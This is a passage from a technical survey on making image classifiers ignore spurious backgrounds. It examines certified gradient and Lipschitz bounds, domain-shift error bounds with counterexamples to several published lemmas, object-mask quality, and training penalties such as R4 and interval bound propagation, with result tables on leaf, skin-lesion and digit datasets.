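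R4 then measures how far the gradient can move from its value at the training image. For each background value, it picks whichever end of the range is further from that gradient. If g is the background gradient at the training image and η collects these ends, then by the triangle inequality

G ≤ ‖g‖₂ + ‖η − g‖₂

In the example, this gives 6 + 1 = 7, although the true maximum is 6. Taking the larger absolute value of each range's two endpoints gives 6 and never exceeds the sum.

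Both terms of the sum are necessary. Ghitu and colleagues define R4 as a penalty on the largest gradient, but all three of their procedures for computing it measure only the change in the gradient. They state that if this change is small enough, neither the prediction nor the gradient responds to the background. The function f(b) = 5b is a counterexample. Its gradient never changes, so the measured change is zero, but its output changes by 5 for every unit change in b. Adding the gradient at the training image, which an ordinary gradient penalty also controls, makes the guarantee hold.

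Another gap affects only networks without ReLU. Ghitu and colleagues assume that the activation function never decreases, so they compute its output range by evaluating it at the two ends of the input range. But the backward pass uses the function's slope, which can rise and then fall. For 3 tanh(5b), the slope is 0.003 at both ends of [−1, 1], so evaluating only the ends would again miss the maximum of 15. ReLU doesn't cause this error because its slope only steps up from 0 to 1, and Ghitu and colleagues report gradient ranges only for networks that use ReLU.

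### Measured gradient ranges

Ghitu and colleagues computed certified gradient ranges for networks they had trained in different ways. They call the width of these ranges fragility. In two of their four datasets, DecoyMNIST (handwritten digits) and DecoyDERM (skin lesions), a small patch in a corner of each training image reveals the label. ISIC also shows skin lesions, with coloured patches beside half of the benign ones, and Plant shows leaves against a laboratory background. The table gives the average fragility for the patch or background.

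| Dataset | Standard training | Gradient penalty | R4 with sampling | R4 with search | R4 with intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DecoyMNIST | 497 | 4.4 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 0.93 |
| DecoyDERM | 6,742 | 5,763 | 3,790 | 3,505 | 1.3 |
| ISIC | 0.42 | 0.0017 | 1.4 | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| Plant | 4,011 | 4,520 | 1,286 | 1,788 | 89 |

On DecoyDERM, the gradient penalty hardly narrowed the ranges, while interval training narrowed them by a factor of about 5,000. This fits the argument that controlling the gradient at the training images does little to control the gradient around them. On DecoyMNIST, where the network has only one hidden layer, the gradient penalty narrowed the ranges by 99%.

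A narrow range proves that the gradient is nearly constant, but a wide one may result from loose intervals. Ghitu and colleagues take extreme values as a sign that an imperceptible change can drastically alter the gradient. To show that, they would have to find such a change, for example with their own search. Interval training also minimises the quantity reported in the table, so part of its advantage may be that it produces networks whose gradients intervals can bound tightly.

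A narrow range is not always desirable. On ISIC, the gradient penalty gave the narrowest range, 0.0017, but the range for the rest of the image was about as narrow, at 0.002. Ghitu and colleagues infer that this network barely responds to any part of the image. Interval training on DecoyDERM was more selective, with a range 454 wide outside the patch and 1.3 wide inside it.

Even a width of 1.3 may not keep a prediction from changing. Suppose the width is an L2 norm, and a colour patch of 10 by 10 pixels changes by 0.5 in each of its 300 values. The distance is then 8.7, and the allowed change in the gradient alone could move the output by 11, far more than a typical lead of 2. For standard training, it could move the output by about 58,000. Ghitu and colleagues do not give the size of the region for which they computed the ranges, so it is unclear whether this patch change falls inside it.

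### Certified regions and real backgrounds

A background swap is large by certification standards. In the earlier examples, a typical change of 0.25 per value gave an L2 distance of about 75 for a full-sized colour photograph and 5.4 for a small grey image.

Wicker and colleagues certified gradients on 28 by 28 pixel medical images for changes of up to 0.025 per value, a tenth of a typical background change. They obtained useful guarantees only for networks trained with their interval method. For a small fully connected network on handwritten digits, they proved that no possible image could concentrate the gradient in a corner. Intervals can therefore sometimes cover the whole input space, but this proof rules out only certain gradient patterns and does not limit the size of the gradient.

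Heo and colleagues recommend interval training only for networks with fewer than four layers. Ghitu and colleagues tested R4 on models as large as ResNet-18, but only with sampling and search, and report no interval results for those models.

Other methods bound the local Lipschitz constant without computing intervals for the gradient. Jordan and Dimakis's method computes the constant exactly but works only for small networks. Multiplying together the largest stretching factors of all the layers takes little compute and gives a bound that is valid at any distance from the training image, but the bound is usually very loose.

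*ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2025) presents a method between these extremes. It works through the network layer by layer, using the permitted region to narrow down each neuron's possible slopes. In one test, a random network with 30 layers and five inputs had a gradient norm of 0.0015 at the centre of the region, while the product of its layer factors was 3 × 10¹⁰. The new bounds came close to the gradient norm, but those from the most accurate version of the method dropped sharply only once the radius had shrunk to 1/25. Xu and Sivaranjani note that for large regions, a local bound is close to the global one and hardly worth the extra computation.

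They also tested a digit classifier with three hidden layers of 128 neurons. If L bounds the Lipschitz constant of the full logit vector, the difference between two logits changes by at most √2 L per unit of distance, so a margin of m guarantees that the label stays the same up to a distance of m/(√2 L). The local bounds guaranteed an average distance 6.14 times that guaranteed by the product of the layer factors. But the largest region they analysed had an L2 radius of 0.5, and swapping the background in an image of this size moves the image about eleven times that far.

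Some networks are built to be easier to certify. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) constructs every layer so that it cannot increase the distance between two inputs, which keeps the Lipschitz constant at or below 1 everywhere. This works for ImageNet models with one to two billion parameters, so network size is less of an obstacle than it was. The paper reports certified accuracy at a radius of 1, which requires a margin above 1.41. Guaranteeing a label over a distance of 75 would require a margin above 106.

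| Certified result | Images | Largest change covered | Typical background swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wicker and colleagues, gradient | 28 × 28, colour | 0.025 per value | 0.25 per value |
| Xu and Sivaranjani, label | 28 × 28, grey | L2 distance of 0.5 | 5.4 |
| Hu and colleagues, label | ImageNet | L2 distance of 1 | 75 |

Guarantees in the maximum norm look even smaller on large images. An L2 radius of 1 covers all changes of up to 1/388 per value, which is less than one of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file. Randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a vote, has the same problem. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) describes the method's certified radii in this norm as inherently small.

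Better algorithms cannot close this gap as long as the guarantee covers changes to every pixel. Suppose a cow fills the 40% of the photograph that is not background, and someone replaces it with a horse of the same outline. If the pixel values change by 0.25 on average, the L2 distance is about 61, less than the 75 for a new background. A classifier that gets both animals right must change its answer somewhere between the two photographs, so their guaranteed distances cannot add up to more than 61. A guarantee that covers a distance of 75 must therefore hold the object fixed and let only the background vary.

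Existing tools can handle this restriction. The competition's file format specifies a range for each input, so a user can give object pixels a range of zero width. Xu and Sivaranjani's method can bound the response to any subset of inputs, although their image experiments vary all pixels together. Fixing the object removes the limit of 61, but it still leaves about 90,000 background values free to vary in a full-sized photograph. The ranges for those values must also be about ten times as wide as those Wicker and colleagues certified on much smaller images.

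## From one pair of images to a whole domain: what must be assumed

Two steps turn a limit on how much one output changes into a limit on how many more mistakes a classifier makes in a new domain. The first converts the change in output into a change in error, which is simple arithmetic. The second averages over all images, which works only if the two domains differ in little besides their backgrounds.

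### From a change in output to a change in error

Suppose a classifier has a single output f between −1 and 1, and the label y is 1 for a cow and −1 for a camel. The squared error for an image x is (f(x) − y)². Paired images x_S and x_T have the same label, so their squared errors differ by

(f(x_T) − f(x_S)) × (f(x_T) + f(x_S) − 2y)

The second factor lies between −4 and 4. The squared error therefore changes by at most four times the change in output, and averaging over all pairs gives

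|squared error in target − squared error in source| ≤ 4 × average of |f(x_T) − f(x_S)|

By the path argument, each output changes by at most G‖d‖, where G is the background sensitivity and ‖d‖ is the distance between the two images. At a distance of 75, keeping the rise in squared error below 0.1 requires a G below 0.00033.

The image pairs can be hypothetical. Both images in a pair show the same labeled object, with one background drawn from those that occur with it in the source domain and the other from those that occur with it in the target domain. If each combination of object and label is equally common in both domains, the images with source backgrounds have the same distribution as the source domain, and those with target backgrounds have the same distribution as the target domain. The difference between the two domains' average errors then equals the average difference in error within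 pairs.

If the margin can fall by at most B within a pair, an image with a source margin above B stays correctly classified. Accuracy therefore falls by at most the share of source images with margins between 0 and B. For example, if the logit differences have a background sensitivity of 0.02 and the distance is 75, B is 1.5. If a network classifies 90% of source images correctly, and 12% of all source images have margins between 0 and 1.5, its target accuracy is at least 78%. The loss can equal this bound. In the earlier example where every margin fell by 0.5, the network with 80% accuracy lost 17 percentage points, exactly the share of its images with margins between 0 and 0.5.

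### A published bound that averages too early

Hong and colleagues state a similar result for squared error as their Lemma 2, but with the absolute value outside the average. With E_S and E_T for averages over the two domains, their bound on the change in squared error is

4 |E_T[f(x)] − E_S[f(x)]| + |E_T[y²] − E_S[y²]|

Extending the bound from one pair of images to a whole domain requires assuming that outputs and labels lie between −1 and 1, and that the relation between object pixels and labels is the same in both domains.

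A simple example refutes this. Suppose cows and camels are equally common. In the source domain, all backgrounds are grey and the output is always 0, so the squared error is 1 for every image. In the target domain, half of each species stand on grass, where the output is 1, and half on sand, where it is −1. The squared error is then 0 for half the animals and 4 for the other half, so the average rises from 1 to 2. But the average output is 0 in both domains and y² is always 1, so by the lemma the average error could not change.

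A classifier that uses only the background does even worse. Suppose cows stand on grass and camels on sand in the source domain, and the target domain reverses this. The classifier goes from always right to always wrong, and its squared error rises from 0 to 4, the largest possible value. Its average output is again 0 in both domains, so the published bound is zero for the kind of model that the lemma should rule out.

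The mistake is in two steps of the proof. For a single pair, f² changes by at most twice the change in f, and y·f by at most the change in f. Hong and colleagues apply these limits to the domain averages, citing the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. But rises and falls in f can cancel in the average of f without cancelling in the average of f² or y·f. Applying both limits to each pair and then averaging repairs the proof and gives the paired bound above. In the coin-flip example, the output changes by 1 in every pair, so the repaired bound is 4, compared with a true rise of 1.

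### Cross-entropy and probabilities near zero

In Lemma 3, Hong and colleagues bound the change in cross-entropy loss, −log p_y, by Cε when no probability changes by more than ε between the domains. Here C is 1 divided by the smallest probability. The bound is correct for paired images because the slope of −log p is −1/p, but C grows without limit as the smallest probability approaches zero. The table shows the effect of a 0.04 fall in probability.

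| Probability of the correct class | Rise in loss | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 to 0.86 | 0.045 | 0.047 |
| 0.50 to 0.46 | 0.083 | 0.087 |
| 0.05 to 0.01 | 1.61 | 4 |

If the correct class's logit is 10 below its only rival's, its probability is about 0.000045 and C is about 22,000. C is also larger than necessary if the minimum is taken over all classes, as in their formula, because the loss depends only on the correct class. With probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, C would be 100, but if the correct class has probability 0.98, a constant just above 1 is enough for small changes.

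Using logits avoids the problem. The loss equals log(exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K)) − z_y. If no logit changes by more than h, each term changes by at most h, so the loss changes by at most 2h, however small the probabilities are. With two classes, the fall in probability from 0.05 to 0.01 corresponds to the logits moving by 0.825 each in opposite directions, which gives a bound of 1.65, close to the actual loss change of 1.61.

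A tighter version uses differences between logits. If the correct class's logit minus each other class's logit falls by at most B, the loss rises by at most B.

### The object pixels must stay the same

Outdoors, a new background usually brings new light. If the object pixels change by d_obj and the background pixels by d_bg, the path argument gives

|f(x_T) − f(x_S)| ≤ G ‖d_bg‖ + G_obj ‖d_obj‖

where G_obj is the largest norm of the object part of the gradient on the path. In the two-pixel function 3x₁ + 4x₂², suppose the object pixel falls from 0.6 to 0.5 while the background pixel rises from 0.5 to 1. The output changes by −0.3 + 3 = 2.7, and the bound is 3 × 0.1 + 8 × 0.5 = 4.3.

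Training can push G towards zero, but not G_obj, because a classifier must respond to the object. The object term can also be large. If a cow fills 40% of a full-sized photograph and a cloud darkens each of the cow's pixel values by 0.1, the object part of the image changes by an L2 distance of 24.5. With a G_obj of 0.1, this alone could change a logit by 2.45, which is more than a typical lead of 2.

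Changes of size or position are even harder to handle. If the cow stands closer to the camera, some pixels that showed grass now show cow. The background term can cover only pixels that lie outside the cow in both images, and the object term must cover the rest. A shadow on the ground is part of the background, but a branch's shadow across the cow's flank changes the object.

Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen (2017), in *Conditional Variance Penalties and Domain Shift Robustness*, show how much harm such changes can do. They trained a network to recognise whether people in photographs wore glasses, and lowered the image quality of the training photographs with glasses. The network's error rate was 2% on new photographs with the same link between glasses and low image quality, but 65% when they reversed the link. Image quality affects the face as well as the background, so a small background gradient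 would not have prevented this.

Pixel distance is the wrong measure for some changes. A change in brightness can be described by a single number, even though it alters tens of thousands of pixel values. Kumar (2022), in *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts*, randomises the input over a family of such transformations, including colour and brightness shifts. This guarantees a minimum accuracy when the images in a domain undergo limited changes of that kind.

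### The mix of objects must stay the same

Error can rise even if no output changes. Suppose a classifier ignores the background and misclassifies 10% of cows and 40% of camels. If 90% of the animals in the source domain are cows and the rest are camels, its error rate there is 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 40% = 13%. If only 10% of the animals in the target domain are cows, its error rate there is 37%. The 24-point increase comes from the change in the proportion of cows, not from backgrounds, so a G of zero does not limit it.

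If the class frequencies in the target domain are known, they are easy to account for by weighting the source error of each class by its target frequency, which gives 37% here, and then adding the paired bound for the change in background. This does not help if the mix within a class changes, for example if the target domain has more calves and the classifier is bad at calves.

The mix often changes in practice, as *Chaos Is a LADDER* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes for the camera-trap locations in the iWildCam benchmark.

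Lemma 2 of Hong and colleagues does not exclude such a change either. They treat equal averages of y² as meaning the label distribution has not shifted, but when the labels are 1 and −1, y² is 1 whatever the mix of labels. For example, if a classifier always outputs 1, for "cow", and cows drop from 90% to 10% of the animals, its average squared error rises from 0.4 to 3.6, while the bound in the lemma stays at zero.

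### The label must depend on the object in the same way

A European annotator may use the label "elk" for an animal that a North American annotator would label "moose". A classifier trained on North American labels then predicts "moose" in both domains and is wrong in the European one. If a fraction q of the image pairs have different labels in the two domains, the possible fall in accuracy increases by at most q.

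The paired bound allows the same object to have different labels, as long as the probability of each label given the object is the same in both domains. For example, an animal in fog may be a cow in 70% of cases and a horse in 30%, provided these shares are the same in both domains. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* assumes that the object determines the label, which is stronger than necessary.

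For some labels, though, the correct answer depends on the surroundings. One example is labelling squirrels as native or introduced. Grey squirrels are native to North America and introduced in Britain, and the reverse is true of Eurasian red squirrels. A small background sensitivity guarantees mistakes on this task, because a classifier that ignores the surroundings gives each species the same label on both continents and is right for only half of an evenly mixed set of photographs.

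A classifier that adds a score for the surroundings to a score for the species can still get at most three of the four combinations right. Jiang and colleagues prove a more general result for a model in which the rule linking object to label varies steadily from domain to domain. In that model, any predictor that simply adds the two kinds of evidence has an average excess loss, with a lower bound that grows with the variation in the rule.

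LADDER, the method Jiang and colleagues propose, trains a separate classifier for each source domain. It then uses unlabelled images from the target domain to measure how far that domain's style is from each source, and gives each classifier a weight that falls exponentially with distance. With two sources at distances of 1 and 2, and a scale of 1, the weights are 73% and 27%. The surroundings across a whole set of images thus determine how the classifiers are combined, without serving as evidence about any single animal. Jiang and colleagues report higher accuracy on iWildCam. The paired bound does not directly cover such a system, because the classifier changes between domains.

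More often, context helps classify an unclear object but does not define the label. If the link between background and label also holds in the target domain, removing the classifier's reliance on the background brings no benefit and lowers accuracy there too, by 8 percentage points in the two-feature example.

What belongs to the object can also be a matter of choice. Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen ask whether grey is an integral part of an elephant, or whether a coloured elephant is still an elephant. A mask cannot resolve this, because the colour and the shape occupy the same pixels.

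### Some limit must hold on how far backgrounds move

A value of G holds only for the set of backgrounds used to compute it. Suppose the bound of 1.5 on the fall in margin holds for pairs up to a distance of 75, and 5% of pairs are further apart. The margin could fall by any amount for those 5%, so they all count as possible errors. In the example with 90% source accuracy, the guaranteed target accuracy drops from 78% to 73%.

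Without any photographs from the target domain, only the range of pixel values limits the distance. If the background has about 90,317 values and each can change by at most 1, the distance is at most about 301. To guarantee that no possible background overturns a lead of 2, G must then be below 0.0067, a quarter of the limit at a distance of 75. That G must also hold over the whole set of possible backgrounds.

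Multiplying the average G by the average distance gives too small a bound on the average output change when pairs with a larger G also tend to have a larger distance. Suppose half of the pairs have a G of 0.04 and a distance of 100, and the other half have a G of 0 and a distance of 50. The average bound is 2, but the product of the averages is only 1.5. Multiplying the largest G by the average distance is safe.

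The distance also depends on how the images are paired. Suppose 10% of cows in the source domain stand on sand and the rest on grass, and the target domain has the same kinds of picture but with 20% on sand. Pairing at random would match different grass backgrounds, at distances of around 75. Pairing as many images as possible with identical ones leaves only 10% of the cow images on grass to be paired with images on sand, so the average distance is 7.5. Accuracy on cows can then fall by at most 10 points, whatever G is.

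### The mask must be right

Mask errors affect the guarantee and the training differently. If the object mask is too large and includes a strip of grass around the cow, the bound can fail, because the strip changes with the background but G leaves out the network's response to it. In the extreme case, a network that relies only on the strip has a G of zero, but its prediction still changes.

If the mask is too small and leaves out the cow's legs, G includes the response to the legs. The bound still holds, because the legs are the same in both images of a pair, but it is looser than necessary. Adding a penalty on G during training is harmful, because it trains the network to ignore the legs.

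Ghitu and colleagues corrupted the masks used by R4, their penalty on background gradients, to test the effect on training. Their masks mark the background, so "dilation" spreads the background mask over the object, as if the object mask were too small. This lowered worst-group accuracy the most on DecoyMNIST and DecoyDERM. Shrinking the background mask, as if the object mask were too large, had little effect. Shifting the mask slightly or completely misplacing it also lowered accuracy, particularly on DecoyDERM. A generous object mask was therefore safer for accuracy, although a tight one is safer for the guarantee.

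The small effect of shrinking the mask may not carry over to real backgrounds. In both datasets, any part of the corner patch that the mask misses still reveals the label. A network could learn to use that part, and Ghitu and colleagues do not explain why their network used it so little. They also cite evidence that suppressing one misleading cue can make a model rely more on others. Grass left inside an object mask that extends past the object could become such a cue.

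They advise practitioners to prioritize the quality of masks over their number. On DecoyMNIST, the version of R4 trained with intervals maintained its worst-group accuracy as the share of images with masks fell, until no masks remained.

#### What discarding part of the object costs

Hong and colleagues' Lemma 4 shows why masks that cut into the object do harm. They prove that the best possible predictor from a subset of the object features never has a lower loss in the source domain than the best possible predictor from all of them. For squared error, the extra loss is the average variance of the full predictor's output among images with the same values for the subset's features. If the background in the two-feature example is replaced with a second, equally informative object feature, such as the shape of the legs, using both features gives 92.1% accuracy, and a mask that hides the legs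 reduces it to 84.1%. The legs remain informative in the target domain, so hiding them reduces accuracy there too.

They add that the loss is strictly higher if a discarded feature carries any further information about the label. This holds for cross-entropy but not always for squared error. If a feature shows only whether the label is 0 or is equally likely to be 1 or −1, the best prediction is 0 in both cases, so discarding the feature does not increase the loss. This exception cannot occur when there are only two possible labels.

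The same proof applies to discarding the background. In the source domain, the best predictor from the whole image is at least as good as the best predictor from the object alone. Lemma 4 is therefore an argument against discarding anything, and the case for discarding the background depends entirely on the target domain.

#### How good automatic masks are

Drawing masks by hand is slow, so many projects use networks to produce them. *ForAug (2025)* describes three ways such masks fail on ImageNet. They often spread beyond the labelled part, as with bell cotes, the small bell housings on roofs. They miss some objects in images that contain several. In under 10% of training images, the mask covers almost everything, leaving so few background pixels that a penalty on the background gradient has almost no effect.

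Choosing masks with a classifier creates a different risk. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* describes a procedure that selects the image region for which a classifier gives the correct class the highest probability. If the classifier has learned to associate water with waterbirds, that region may be the water. On Waterbirds, the procedure chose something other than the bird in only 5 of 100 sampled images. Accuracy was 96.0% with the selected masks and 96.7% with the true masks.

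*Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* reduces the damage from uncertain edges by using two masks per image. A strict mask cuts out the object with little background attached, and a generous mask removes the object from its old background, leaving little of the object behind. One could also use both masks for the bound, computing G with the strict mask to keep the guarantee valid and training with the generous one to protect the object.

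Hong and colleagues tested masks from the Segment Anything Model (SAM), a general network for outlining things in pictures. On VLCS, a benchmark of four photograph collections, they trained classifiers with SAM masks and without any masks. Accuracy was lower with SAM masks on all four collections, by 0.1 to 2.7 percentage points, although they conclude that the masks improved performance. A second measure, AUC, improved on only one collection. The masks were often irrelevant, fragmented or nearly empty, so a penalty based on them would have suppressed parts of the object.

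### Bounds based on optimal transport

A more general approach to domain shift does not require paired images to show the same object. Source images can be matched with target images in any way, and the smallest average distance between matched images is the Wasserstein distance from optimal transport. If a function of the image has Lipschitz constant L, its average differs between the domains by at most L times this distance.

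The loss, however, depends on the label as well as the image. *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (Gokavarapu, Gadde and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the relation between image and label is the same in both domains, and bounds the rise in average loss by the product of the classifier's Lipschitz constant, the loss's Lipschitz constant and the Wasserstein distance. The bound does not hold, because its proof compares the losses at two images as if both had the labels of the first. The classifier that always answers "cow" is again a counterexample. Its Lipschitz constant is zero, so the bound allows no rise in loss, but its error rate goes from 10% to 90% when cows drop from 90% to 10% of the animals.

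Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, include the missing term. Their bound is

target error ≤ source error + L_h L′ W + L K

W is the transport distance between the images, with a small extra term that makes the best matching unique. L_h is the Lipschitz constant of the classifier, and L′ and L limit how fast the loss changes with the output and the label, respectively. K is the average difference between the labels of matched images. For the classifier that always predicts "cow", at least 80% of the matched pairs must have different labels, and K accounts for the rise. For two-class cross-entropy with probabilities between a and 1 − a, L′ is 1/a, so small probabilities cause the same problem as in Lemma 3 of Hong and colleagues.

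The paired bound is a special case in which matched images have the same object and label, so K is zero and only the sensitivity to the background matters. A matching chosen by pixel distance alone may pair images with different labels. Suppose cows stand on grass and horses on sand in the source domain, and the target domain reverses this. In the earlier example, replacing a cow with a horse of the same outline moved the image a distance of 61, and replacing the background moved it 75. The matching with the smallest total distance therefore keeps the backgrounds and exchanges the animals. Every matched pair then has different labels. With labels of 0 and 1 and absolute error, K alone adds 1 to the bound, which is still true but no longer rules anything out.

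Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen avoid such exchanges by measuring transport distance only among images with the same label and the same individual object. They show that for small shifts, the worst average loss is approximately the source loss plus a penalty proportional to how much the loss varies among images of the same object. They caution that higher-order terms may dominate for larger shifts.

Transport distances are also difficult to estimate from samples, because two samples from the same distribution look far apart when the images have many dimensions. This error shrinks only as N^(−1/k) for N images in k dimensions, so halving it in 20 dimensions takes about a million times as many images. Chen and Xia correct for this by splitting each sample in half and subtracting the squared distances within domains from the squared distances between them. If the estimates are 5 between domains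 and 4 within them, the corrected distance is √(25 − 16) = 3.

The image experiments measured distances between a network's internal representations instead of between pixels, so L_h covers only the last layer. The estimated bound followed the test error closely on coloured digits. On PACS, which mixes photographs with paintings, cartoons and sketches, it was looser but followed the same trend. Estimating K requires labelled target images, and anyone who has those can measure the target error directly. The estimate is therefore more useful for finding out which kind of shift caused a failure than for predicting one.

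## Training for low background sensitivity, and the results

Every guarantee so far takes the network's background sensitivity as given. Developers can also try to lower it during training, by adding a term to the usual loss:

total loss = cross-entropy + λ × penalty

A larger λ gives the penalty more weight relative to accuracy on the training images. The methods differ mainly in what they penalise, and only some penalise a quantity that appears in the bound.

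### The gradient penalty

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, penalised the background gradient at each training image. Their penalty adds up, over all images with masks,

‖(1 − M) ⊙ ∇(log p₁ + … + log p_K)‖₂²

Training penalizes the gradient on the background rather than enlarging the gradient on the object, because nobody knows in advance how large the object gradient should be. The recommended penalty weight λ makes the penalty and the cross-entropy similar in size, and was 1,000 in most of the experiments.

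With two classes, the sum over classes equals log p + log(1 − p), which changes 1 − 2p times as fast as the log-odds. The penalty therefore includes 64% of the squared background gradient of the log-odds when p = 0.9, but none of it at the decision boundary (p = 0.5), where the smallest change of background can flip the label. Training moves most images away from the boundary, so this matters mainly for the hard ones.

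A toy experiment shows that the penalty can change which rule a network learns. Ross and colleagues made images of 5 by 5 pixels in which either of two rules gave the label: whether the four corners had the same colour, and whether three pixels in the top row all had different colours. Networks trained without the penalty always learned the corner rule, but penalising sensitivity to the corners made them learn the top-row rule instead. This required masks for about 5% of the images, or only 0.2% if every training step included some images with masks.

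Ross and colleagues' image test, Decoy MNIST, puts a 4-by-4-pixel grey square in a corner of each handwritten digit image. The square's shade indicates the digit in training but is random in testing. A small network reached 96% test accuracy on ordinary digits but only 55% after training with the squares. They report that the penalty overcomes this problem.

They also propose a variant for users without masks. It trains one network, marks the pixels where its gradient is largest, penalises the next network's gradient at those pixels, and repeats. This produces several classifiers that use different evidence, and an expert picks the one that uses the best evidence.

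### Changing the backgrounds

Another remedy is to break the link between background and label in the training set. Xiao and colleagues trained a network on ImageNet-9 objects pasted onto backgrounds from random classes, which nearly closed the accuracy gap between same-class and random backgrounds. In the two-feature example, this works because making b independent of the label changes the best log-odds from 2o + 2b to 2o, so minimizing cross-entropy removes the reliance on background without a penalty. However, the developer has to cut out objects and paste them convincingly.

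Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen leave the photographs unchanged. They group training images that show the same object with the same label, and penalise the variance of the output within each group. For a pair of images, this variance is a quarter of the squared difference between their outputs. The earlier example, 3 tanh(5b), rises by about 6 between b = −1 and b = 1 but is almost flat at both ends. For a pair of images at these two values, a gradient penalty is close to zero, whereas the variance penalty is about 9. The method needs no masks, and it also covers changes that affect object pixels, such as poor image quality. But it needs several images of the same object, and it controls the output only for the kinds of change found among those images.

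Heo and colleagues generate the changes automatically. They add the loss on the worst altered background to the loss on the original image:

penalty = max of loss(x + (1 − M) ⊙ ε, y), with every value of ε between −κ and κ

Computing this maximum exactly is impractical, so they try three approximations. The first averages the loss over random changes. The second searches for a harmful change by repeated gradient steps. The third, IBP-Ex, uses interval bound propagation to get a range for each logit, then computes the loss from the lowest logit of the correct class and the highest logits of the others. For example, if an image shows a cow, the "cow" logit lies between 2 and 4, and the only other class's logit lies between 0 and 3, the loss is log(1 + exp(3 − 2)), or 1.31, even if no single background produces both the 2 and the 3. They also combine the search and interval methods with the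 gradient penalty.

### Many background pixels

Heo and colleagues caution that training on altered backgrounds becomes weaker as the number of background pixels grows. In their Proposition 1, a linear model predicts a number y from D background features and one object feature. Each background feature equals y exactly, and the object feature equals y plus noise of variance 1/K. Training adds independent random noise to the background features. The fitted weights are

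1/(D + K) for each background feature and K/(D + K) for the object feature

With K = 10, a single background feature receives 9% of the weight, ten together receive 50%, and 1,000 together receive 99%. The share grows because the model can average the background features, which largely cancels their independent noise.

The formula assumes training noise of variance 1. With variance s², the background's share is D/(D + s²K), so keeping the share constant requires more noise as the number of pixels grows. Replacing whole backgrounds avoids this problem because it shifts many pixels together. If all D features move by the same random amount with variance s², the share is 1/(1 + s²K), which is 9% in the example for any D.

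The proposition applies only to random noise, though Heo and colleagues use it to explain a weakness of perturbation training in general. They also argue that adding the gradient penalty helps. In this linear model, however, random noise and the gradient penalty are the same method and have the same weakness, because adding noise of variance s² raises the average squared error by s² times the squared norm of the background gradient. The worst-case versions avoid this weakness. The worst change of κ in every background feature moves the output by κ times the sum of the background weights' absolute values, and that sum does not shrink when the model spreads the weight over more features. In deep networks, the search may still miss the worst change and intervals may overstate it, but the proposition does not cover either problem.

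### Penalising the largest gradient in a region

R4, the method of Ghitu and colleagues, comes closest to the bound. As they define it, its penalty is

max of ‖(1 − M) ⊙ ∇f(x + (1 − M) ⊙ ξ)‖₂, with ‖ξ‖ ≤ ε

This is the background sensitivity G within a distance ε of the training image. The three practical versions, which use sampling, search and intervals, penalise only how much the gradient changes within that distance.

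### Results on photographs of leaves

Heo et al. and Ghitu et al. both tested their methods on photographs of leaves that are either healthy or infected with leaf spot. Ordinary networks classify these photographs partly by the nutrient solution behind the leaf. The table gives worst-group accuracy, which is the lower of the network's accuracies on the two classes. The figures after ± are standard deviations across training runs.

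| Training method | Heo and colleagues | Ghitu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 54.8% | 52.5% ± 10.0 |
| Gradient penalty | 68.2% | 64.8% ± 20.6 |
| Random changes | 64.5% | – |
| Search | 78.5% | – |
| Intervals (IBP-Ex) | 73.8% | 72.4% ± 21.2 |
| Search and gradient penalty | 76.7% | – |
| Intervals and gradient penalty | 80.1% | 76.0% ± 5.1 |
| R4 with sampling | – | 66.5% ± 29.2 |
| R4 with search | – | 79.2% ± 5.7 |
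| R4 with intervals | – | 82.3% ± 1.1 |

In both sets of results, controlling the network's behaviour around the training images worked better than a gradient penalty alone. The sizes of the gains are less certain. In Ghitu and colleagues' experiments, the gradient penalty raised accuracy by 12 points with a spread of 21 points between runs, so a single run could easily have been worse than standard training. The interval version of R4 had the highest average and the smallest spread.

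Heo and colleagues state that combined methods are better than their parts on every dataset, but here the search version did better without the gradient penalty.

The test is also mild. Heo and colleagues had no photographs from outside the laboratory, so they took test images from the same collection and set every background pixel to a constant, the training-set average. This removes the background evidence without adding misleading evidence, as a photograph from a new place might. They acknowledge that any method that diverts a network from the background should do well on this test.

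### Two datasets with the same name

The two papers' results on "Decoy-MNIST" are not comparable because the papers use different versions of the dataset. Ghitu and colleagues follow the design of Ross and colleagues, which puts a small patch in one corner. In Heo and colleagues' version, the misleading cue fills half the image, the cue and the digit swap sides at random, and the cue always indicates a wrong digit in testing. On the corner patches, the gradient penalty alone reached a worst-group accuracy of 85.4%, and R4 with intervals reached 94.7%. On the half-images, the gradient penalty alone reached 46.2%, and intervals with the gradient penalty reached 95.0%.

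The half-image version shows why combining methods can help. Heo and colleagues measured the gradient on the misleading half of the training images. Its median norm was 0.0023 with the gradient penalty and 6.7 with interval training, but relative to the gradient on the digit, it was 0.26 with the gradient penalty and 0.05 with interval training. The gradient penalty had weakened the network's response to the whole image, including the digit, while interval training had kept a strong response to the digit but left some response to the cue. Each method alone gave a worst-group accuracy below 50%, and the two together gave 95.0%.

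### What the object loses

A rise in worst-group accuracy does not always mean that a network distinguishes the classes better. On ISIC, a collection of skin lesion images in which half of the benign images contain a coloured patch, Heo and colleagues found that the gradient penalty raised accuracy on benign lesions without a patch from 55.9% to 67.1%, but lowered it on cancers from 79.6% to 63.2%. The average of the two groups fell from 67.8% to 65.2%. On images without a patch, the network had mostly become more likely to classify lesions as benign, which is a serious drawback in a test for cancer. Search combined with the gradient penalty did better, reaching 69.6% on benign lesions without a patch and 70.4% on cancers, an average gain of about two points.

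Ghitu and colleagues found a similar trade-off on ISIC. The gradient penalty raised worst-group accuracy from 51.7% to 63.0% but lowered average accuracy across groups from 82.0% to 72.5%. R4 with sampling raised worst-group accuracy to 78.2% and average accuracy to 87.3%. It did better on ISIC than R4 with intervals, which had done better on leaves.

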